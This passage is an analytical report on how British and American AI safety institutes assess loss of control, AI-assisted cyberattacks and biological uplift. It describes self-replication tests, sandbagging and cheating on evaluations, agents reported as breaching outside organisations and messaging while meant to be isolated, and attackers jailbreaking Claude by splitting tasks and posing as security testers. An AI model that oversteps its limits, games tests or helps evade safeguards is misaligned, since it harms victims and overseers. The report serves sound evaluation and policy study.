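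The fifth premise matters most to a government deciding what to fund. If progress is extremely rapid and deceptive alignment is common, waiting for clear proof could leave too little time to develop defences. But both conditions are uncertain and preparing has drawbacks of its own, so the experts called the choice an "evidence dilemma".

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

Bengio's experts agreed that AI systems at the time could not undermine human control and were not capable enough to create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. They disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it worth attention because it could be so severe. They described its probability as particularly contested compared with a number of other AI risks, and attributed part of the disagreement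 to the difficulty of extrapolating from the evidence.

The evidence had changed a little since the interim report of May 2024, which described the likelihood of extreme control failures as "highly contentious". The main new evidence came from tests of OpenAI's o1 model. One outside research organisation reported that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which means pursuing goals by evading human oversight. The experts called the overall advance modest. After they finished writing in December 2024, OpenAI announced strong test results for its next model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that the results were relevant to loss of control, among other risks, but that there was no information yet to confirm or rule out a major new danger.

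Kyle's summary was fair but incomplete. He claimed only that the experts thought loss of control deserved consideration, which they did. He left out their agreement that the models of the time posed no meaningful risk of it, although this would have helped him explain why he put present crimes first. Leaving the subject out of the press release is harder to justify, because the experts had also warned that preparation could take a long time.

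A minister can learn from expert judgement of this sort that informed people are worried and disagree, but not who is right. The interim report had warned that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is scarce but "cannot replace research". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published in June, quotes the experts' split and calls for better ways to assess the risk. Its proposals include measuring how often and why systems use control-undermining abilities against their developers' preferences, and estimating the chance that each of the most promising control strategies would succeed.

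### Tests of self-replication

Britain's AI Security Institute was already measuring some of the abilities in the first premise. It published the results in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of testing on more than 30 frontier models. Most of the report covers cyber, biology and other abilities, but one section covers loss of control.

The institute's main test in this area is RepliBench, which measures skills an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf. As the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* post explains, the researchers broke self-replication into four parts:

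- getting hold of the model's own trained parameters, or weights;
- obtaining money or computing power;
- setting up a working copy on other machines;
- keeping that copy running and out of human control.

They built 20 evaluations from these parts. The institute's post gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another, while the paper's abstract (*RepliBench*) gives 86. Each task runs in a sealed environment, where possible with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. One task requires the agent to open a cloud account, and another requires it to get past a simple identity check.

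In the first published results, from the second quarter of 2025, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. It reached that threshold on nine of the hardest versions. Models were good at buying computing power and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at that point, although they were improving rapidly.

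The *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed 11 of the 20 evaluations over a longer period. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, with ten attempts per task. The report dates models by their release, so the institute could include models older than itself. The comparison covers only the evaluations the institute chose to track, but a rise of that size on the same tasks is good evidence that the skills improved.

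These results are weaker evidence that a model could replicate in practice. An agent would have to get through all the stages in order, and its chance of doing so is lower than a 60% average suggests. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. An agent that could retry would do better, and one that had to avoid detection would do worse. The best models were also strongest at the early stages and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute's tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, so it warned that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". In a press release accompanying the results, the UK government also described the tests as controlled and "not real-world use".

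RepliBench, which tests the separate skills a model would need to replicate itself, was designed to give stronger evidence that a model cannot do so than that it can. A model that fails at those skills probably cannot replicate itself, but one that has them all might still fail at the full task. The AI Security Institute added that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate itself.

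That reassurance depends on the models having performed as well as they could, and the testers could not be sure they did. Some agents reported finishing tasks without taking any action. Others refused after recognising that the environment was a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. The institute also often lacks the access it needs to retrain a model to bring out its full abilities, so its scores may be too low.

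The more worrying version of the same problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The institute confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, and can do it subtly enough that it is hard to detect. To find out whether they also do it unprompted, its researchers ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. They found no case where a model reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that its monitors might miss other kinds of sandbagging.

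Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that more tests of the same type cannot close this gap. Watching what models do can show that an ability is present, they write, but cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that hides a tendency during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They want testers to look inside models as well, and cite a study in which simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Outside testers rarely have the access this requires. But the British institute's own classifiers, which worked well on small models, lost accuracy on a larger model doing a more complex task.

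By the end of 2025 there were measurements for the first premise but very little for the second. In its post on RepliBench, the institute suggested that models may fail to escape control mainly because they lack the ability, not the motivation. It cited experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights to reach a goal. Those experiments used contrived situations, and in December the institute more cautiously reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate or sandbag.

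### What the institutes kept

The British institute continued this work after Kyle changed its name. On 11 March 2025, less than a month later, the AI Security Institute published a post on its technical solutions "for misuse and loss of control", and on 6 May it published its research agenda. It also ran the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems act as people intend, and began building ControlArena, a set of simulated company environments for testing security measures against AI agents. As of October 2026, its home page still lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it works on. Kyle's claim that the work "won't change" was therefore more accurate for loss of control than for bias.

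The American record is thinner. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), officials still planned to keep "safety" in the name in late May, days before Lutnick dropped it, and an early draft of the announcement kept the body's responsibilities largely the same. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that CAISI was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. With him on staff, CAISI has the expertise to study loss of control, even if its mandate leaves that out.

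It is hard to tell from outside whether CAISI tests for loss of control. The closest part of its current mission, as described on NIST's website, is developing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies and universities that advises on measurement, also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists the consortium's six new task groups, which include chemical and biological security and the risks and impacts of AI, but none named for loss of control. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, so the public would not now see any tests it runs for loss of control.

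### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most evidence about AI systems overstepping their limits came from laboratories. On 21 July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities. By then, agents belonging to two American developers had entered the computer systems of outside organisations without authorisation.

In the larger case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests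 going back to April.

These incidents are the first evidence in this debate of AI agents crossing their developers' limits and reaching real victims. They bear most directly on the third premise, that operators may fail to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. It then moved to contain them. Because there was a path to regaining control, this was not a loss of control as Bengio's experts defined it, though it was a serious failure of oversight.

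The incidents offer some support for the second premise, but less than the argument requires. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. That looks like goal misspecification, in which a system pursues a score in a way nobody intended. It also fits the mathematical argument, in which a system breaks limits because they keep it from reaching its goal. But METR's finding does not suggest that the agents were trying to escape human control permanently, or that they behaved well only while watched.

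The developers had set these agents to hack, and in Anthropic's case mistakes in the test setup were part of the cause, so the incidents are little evidence of how often an agent that writes letters or books travel would do anything similar. They also don't show that a model can copy itself and survive on outside machines, which was the weak point in the RepliBench results. But they do make it less safe to assume from those results that agents that perform poorly in simplified settings are unlikely to do harm outside them.

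These cyberattacks complicate the governments' reasoning because no hostile person was behind them. An AI system acting outside its instructions did the same harm to the victims that a criminal would have done. An institute that looked only for criminals and foreign states would have been looking for the wrong cause. If "demonstrable risks" means risks that have already appeared outside the laboratory, unauthorised action by a developer's own agents now qualifies, but the permanent loss of control that the experts argued about still does not.

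## Evidence on cyberattacks and crime

UK AISI has tested models since 2023 for the kind of hacking ability that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. Its results are the main public measurements behind the warnings about AI and cyberattacks. However, the tests don't involve the criminals and hostile states that ministers warned about in 2025. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from AI companies that have caught people misusing their models.

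### From single tasks to a simulated network

The basic cyber test is a capture-the-flag task. Testers set up a computer system with a weakness and hide a short piece of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. The model works alone with tools such as a command line, and passes if it finds the flag. UK AISI has 95 of these tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as breaking into websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). The institute sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. Apprentice tasks need up to about a year, and expert tasks typically need more than ten.

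The score depends on the set-up as well as the model. Testers cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and instructions. When the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. An attacker who made similar improvements could therefore get more out of a model than a standard test suggests. Scores can also overstate a model's skill because of cheating, which the institute has found in all its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by an unintended route may lack the skill the testers meant to measure.

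A real intruder has to do many of these things in sequence, on several machines. To test whether models can do this, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are computer networks that mimic an organisation's. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

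No model finished "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range, until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. A newer version later finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

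These networks are easier targets than many real ones because nobody defends them, they lack common security software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Time horizons and how fast they grow

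UK AISI also summarises a model's results on single tasks as a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an AISI post from May 2026, put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. The model would therefore solve about four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's tasks, though it may take more or less time than the expert.

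If a horizon of *h* minutes doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes:

- with a doubling time of 8 months, a year brings 1.5 doublings, and the horizon reaches about 45 minutes;
- with a doubling time of 4.7 months, a year brings about 2.55 doublings, and the horizon reaches about 94 minutes.

An eight-hour horizon is 30 times the starting point, or nearly five doublings, which would take about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

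UK AISI estimated the 8-month rate in November 2025 and published it the next month in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which called the figure an upper bound. In February 2026, UK AISI revised the estimate internally to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The chart in the *Trends Report* goes back to early 2023, so some of the difference may come from leaving out the slower early years rather than from a change between November and February.

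Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The collection has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. On the faster trend, models would have reached an eight-hour horizon nearly two years after Sonnet 4.5, but these two arrived less than a year after it. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new, faster trend.

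The recent figures are also the least certain, because they depend on those six tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and the institute has timed only a few people on them. UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The earlier trend is more robust. Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the institute calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software tasks.

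### What was known in early 2025

Almost none of this evidence was public when ministers changed their reasons for having the institutes. When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025, no model had completed any of the expert-level tasks in its cyber collection. A model first completed one that April, about two months before Howard Lutnick announced CAISI. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks.

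The US and UK institutes had already published cyber results. In November 2024 they released *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and in December *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They tested both models' abilities in hacking, biology and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. According to the technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each institute ran its own tests, so officials could compare two governments' measurements. Neither Kyle nor Lutnick cited these results.

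The institute's later cyber figures support the upward trend that Kyle reported in his letter to Chi Onwurah. In early 2023 the best model had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 the best model had the same chance on tasks that take more than an hour. But the institute did not publish these figures until its December 2025 report, ten months after his letter. The UK government said then that the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of its thinking on AI.

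There was less evidence of misuse. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that in March 2025 attackers were copying and pasting from chatbots to try to write malware and phishing messages. In June, Anthropic identified an attacker who used Claude during break-ins, with people directing the work. It made the case public in August, after Lutnick's statement.

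Ministers were right about the direction of cyber capabilities but had shown the public little evidence for their view. Criminals and hostile states were already breaking into computers, so the open question was how much AI would help them.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The first detailed case involving a state came in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

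People chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small jobs, so that no single job looked malicious. They also told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the move from one stage to the next. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

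Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but this does not measure how much of the whole operation was automatic. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the software, which was the hardest part of the system, and that the company had therefore avoided calling the attack fully automatic. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

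Outsiders could check very little of this. Investigators who report a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Other organisations can then look for these traces in their own systems. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic published none, so defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, among others, and these recipients may have been able to confirm parts of the account.

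Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the attackers used only standard techniques, which defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but said outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with ordinary tools. Anthropic could not settle this from its own records either, because it could see only what the attackers did with Claude.

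The company said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, that its targets suited China's intelligence service, and that it worked office hours and took weekends off. He said he could not disclose all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested they may have wanted the publicity. China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking.

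Some published details were also wrong. CyberScoop wrote that the group had been accused of breaching at least 30 organisations, confusing targets with victims. Anthropic had written in its web summary that the AI made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this a day after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, listed the campaign as the subject of his testimony for a homeland security hearing the following month, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025). The form also records that Anthropic receives no payment for letting CAISI and UK AISI test its models before release. The American and British governments therefore depend on Anthropic both for access to its models and for the best-known case of their misuse.

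Anthropic had some reason to exaggerate, because describing a model as powerful also advertises it, and the company argued in the report that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. It also had reason to stay quiet, since the attackers had got past its safeguards. The report is good evidence that a capable group tried to automate espionage with a commercial model and sometimes succeeded, but much weaker evidence of how much that success depended on the model.

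### Counting attackers

One case doesn't show how common such attacks are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a network after breaking in.

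Lateral movement is a large part of UK AISI's most realistic test, which uses simulated networks. Few of the attackers Anthropic caught had asked a model to do it. It may still be the right thing to test, because the 54 accounts that did had a higher average risk score than the rest, and GTG-1002 also worked this way.

Anthropic gave each account a risk score out of 100, and the share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concluded that more people were using AI for cyber operations and doing riskier things with it. The scores are better evidence of riskier use than of wider use, and Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also graded one component of the score. Most importantly, Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from banned accounts that it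 had enough detail to classify, so nobody can infer from them what proportion of attackers use AI or whether that proportion is growing.

To measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers, UK AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or improvement, from having AI.

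AI's effect on whether people completed a full attack was generally too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest of the three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. The models' safeguards also slowed people down, since half of those with AI access had at least one request refused.

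The trial included models at least as capable as those available when Kyle and Lutnick spoke, and found little sign that they could turn a novice into a competent hacker. That finding was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two early-2026 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

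Their follow-up was not a trial with human participants, so it does not measure uplift in the same way. One model also built on progress another model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. But the low cost matters more than the exact times, because it means a criminal could afford to fail many times. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper on testing security agents, argues that measuring peak ability without a cost limit gives an incomplete picture.

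### What neither tests nor cases can show

To estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime, a government would need to know how many attacks there are, how many involve AI, and how many of those would have failed without it. UK AISI's tests do not measure any of these, because no one in a test chooses a victim or tries to avoid arrest.

Anthropic's reports show that some attackers use AI, but not how common this is. They leave out attackers who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model on their own machines or went undetected. RAND's trial comes closest to showing what AI adds, but its volunteers attacked practice systems that nobody was defending. AI may also help the defenders of real systems.

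The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It also noted that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on states. The report judged that fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", as TechInformed quoted it.

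Mythos Preview's first complete run through UK AISI's simulated network came after that assessment but does not quite contradict it, because three successes in ten attempts is not reliable. However, an attacker who can easily retry, or attack many companies at once, doesn't need a model that works every time.

### Child abuse images and fraud

The criminal misuse team that Kyle announced in February 2025 worked with the Home Office on problems including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Earlier that month, the UK government had said it would outlaw owning AI tools optimised for making such images.

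For these images, there is little gap between ability and use, because anyone who makes one both commits the crime and shows that the tool can do it. A minister therefore needs no laboratory test to prove the danger. The danger fits even the stricter reading of "demonstrable risks", although Lutnick's examples did not include it. To decide how much to spend, a government needs a count of offences and an estimate of how many would have happened without AI, but the press release for the new team contained neither.

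AI's role in fraud is harder to establish, because criminals cheated people long before AI and a victim may never learn whether a message came from a person or a model. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the experts' findings, lists AI-enabled crime and fraud as an "established" risk and describes the use of AI systems for scams and blackmail as well documented. This supports the claim that such crimes occur, but does not show what share of the total is due to AI.

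The institute's usual methods are also poorly suited to these crimes. It mainly tests large language models, and the testing areas listed in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 include cyber, biology and chemistry, but not child abuse images or fraud. Testing before release also does little about tools that abusers have adapted for themselves. The institute's safeguard tests showed that anyone with an open-weight model can easily remove its trained refusals, and that the developer cannot repair copies other people already have.

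## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

An AI tool does harm as soon as it produces a sexual image of a child, but a model's answer about a virus is many steps away from an attack. Somebody would still have to get the materials, equip a laboratory, carry out delicate work and turn the result into a weapon. Testers can easily score a model's answers, but finding out whether those answers would enable anyone to complete the remaining steps takes months and many volunteers working in a laboratory.

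Researchers use four main methods, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

- question-and-answer benchmarks, which compare a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of experts;
- expert probing, in which specialists question a model at length and judge whether its advice would be useful;
- planning exercises, in which novices write a plan or a set of laboratory instructions, some with AI and some with only the internet;
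- randomised laboratory trials, in which researchers assign novices by lot to work with or without AI and then check what they have made.

Benchmarks test a model without a human user. Experts who probe a model can press it on vague answers, but they also recognize wrong answers that a novice would not. Planning exercises do not require anyone to carry out the plan. Laboratory trials come closest to the real task, although researchers must use harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. None of these methods shows whether people who want a weapon would turn to AI for help.

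### What the British institute measured

UK AISI published its biology and chemistry results in December 2025. It tests models on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, covering experimental design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

According to the AI Security Institute, a model first beat the experts in biology in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which in biology works out to about 61% against the experts' 38%. Models did less well relative to the experts in chemistry but were catching up quickly. On questions about why an experiment had failed, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who averaged 44%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs. Other AI models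 graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute was still working on how to check such graders.

The AI Security Institute cautioned that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the help that a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory. It therefore also asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. Graders scored each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant it lacked something essential. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute had some of them tried in a laboratory to check the scoring. Models were worse at designing the DNA needed for such work. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

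The institute also asked people with no scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Odds are easy to misread. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* turned the figure into "almost five times more likely", which is correct only when success is very rare. If a share *p* of the internet group succeeds, odds 4.7 times as high mean that a share 4.7*p* / (1 − *p* + 4.7*p*) of the AI group succeeds:

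- if 10% succeed with the internet, 34% succeed with AI, which is 3.4 times as many;
- if 40% succeed with the internet, 76% succeed with AI, which is 1.9 times as many.

The institute reported the ratio without either group's success rate, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. AI clearly helped on paper, but how much is uncertain.

Its laboratory evidence was weaker. It reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures and did not say how novices without a model had done. The link between use and success may also reflect persistence, since more persistent people may ask more questions and succeed more often whether or not the answers help.

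### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

Anthropic was one of two companies that acted in 2025 before they had better evidence. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its policy requires these protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but could no longer rule it out. In a small planning exercise for the company, people who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

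OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It applied the safeguards its rules require for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The companies' decisions show that they no longer found their own test results reassuring. The decisions do not show that the models were dangerous, and neither company claimed they did. The companies probably took the risk seriously, since stronger safeguards cost money and can hinder legitimate biologists. But the warnings also advertised their models, as Anthropic's report on espionage did.

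The safeguards made models harder to misuse. The AI Security Institute tested how long an expert would need to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer forbidden questions about biology. The older system took 10 minutes and the newer one more than seven hours. The testers got past the defences of both, as they had with every system they had tested, but the institute expected that a novice would need far longer. It also noted that the answers might be inaccurate or that a novice might be unable to use them.

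### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers help novices in practice. They described their study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its type. Earlier studies had mostly asked people to plan or look things up, and the few that involved laboratory work were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both.

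The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The participants had at most two weeks of laboratory experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. After everyone had four hours of training in using AI, the researchers assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions.

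The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measured RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

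| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval, where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| Core sequence, statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
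| A typical task, statistical model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse, by a difference of one person. AI made a clear difference only in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. But the group's higher success rate on that task fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers counted everyone. It was significant only among people who had attended regularly, and leaving out those who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable.

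The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants had to complete an early step before they could attempt the next. Still, it suggests that AI helped novices get started and go further, even if few of them finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written for general readers by the team behind the trial, says the results "suggest a positive trend" but were not statistically significant.

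Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it came to think they were missing more. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. Unlike the British institute, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better. They could make this comparison only for growing cells, because too few participants succeeded at the other tasks.

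### What the interval allows

The low completion rates left the trial with little power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Actual completion was far lower in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled a novice's odds.

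The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they designed after the trial. The model estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this sort, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

A ratio of 1.42 means different things depending on how many people succeed without AI. Suppose that 20% of novices can complete a task with only the internet. Then:

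- at 0.74, about 15% complete it with AI, so AI does harm, perhaps by sending people in the wrong direction;
- at 1.42, about 28% complete it;
- at 2.62, about 52% complete it.

The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The data are compatible with no help, modest help, or help that more than doubles the success rate. A five- or tenfold increase on a typical task is very unlikely for these AI models and these novices, which weakens claims that AI had already made laboratory skill irrelevant.

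Whether an uplift of 1.42 is small depends on its effect on expected harm. If *n* people a year attempt an attack, each with a probability *p* of success, and a successful attack does harm *h*, the expected harm is *n* × *p* × *h*. Multiplying *p* by 1.42 raises the expected harm by 42% if nothing else changes. Even that modest an increase would matter for an attack that could kill thousands of people. But the trial measured uplift on separate laboratory tasks and did not measure *n*, *h*, or the value of *p* for a real weapon, and if *p* is close to zero, it stays close to zero after a 42% rise.

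The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, particularly the DNA assembly. Completing the sequence therefore did not show that anyone could make a virus independently. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks or work with others, and the researchers barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions.

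### Why the result does not settle the matter for later models

The trial used the best models available in mid-2025. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so participants had little time to use either.

In the transcripts of participants' conversations, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but did badly at DNA assembly, often suggesting the wrong sequences or materials. People with AI ordered their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. UK AISI's tests had found a similar weakness in designing DNA. A model that made fewer mistakes with DNA would remove a real obstacle, and Hong and colleagues pointed to newer systems built for biology that reduce them. They also expected people to get better at using AI, and warned against treating their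 results as an estimate of the worst case.

Better models may help less with the parts of the work that require hands-on skill. RAND's trial of novice hackers also found little uplift, but Claude Code then solved the same challenges with hardly any human help. That could happen quickly because hacking takes place entirely on a computer. A language model cannot handle cells or pipettes, so a novice still has to do the physical work unless a machine does it. It is therefore risky to assume that biology will follow the same path as hacking, though the trial does not rule it out.

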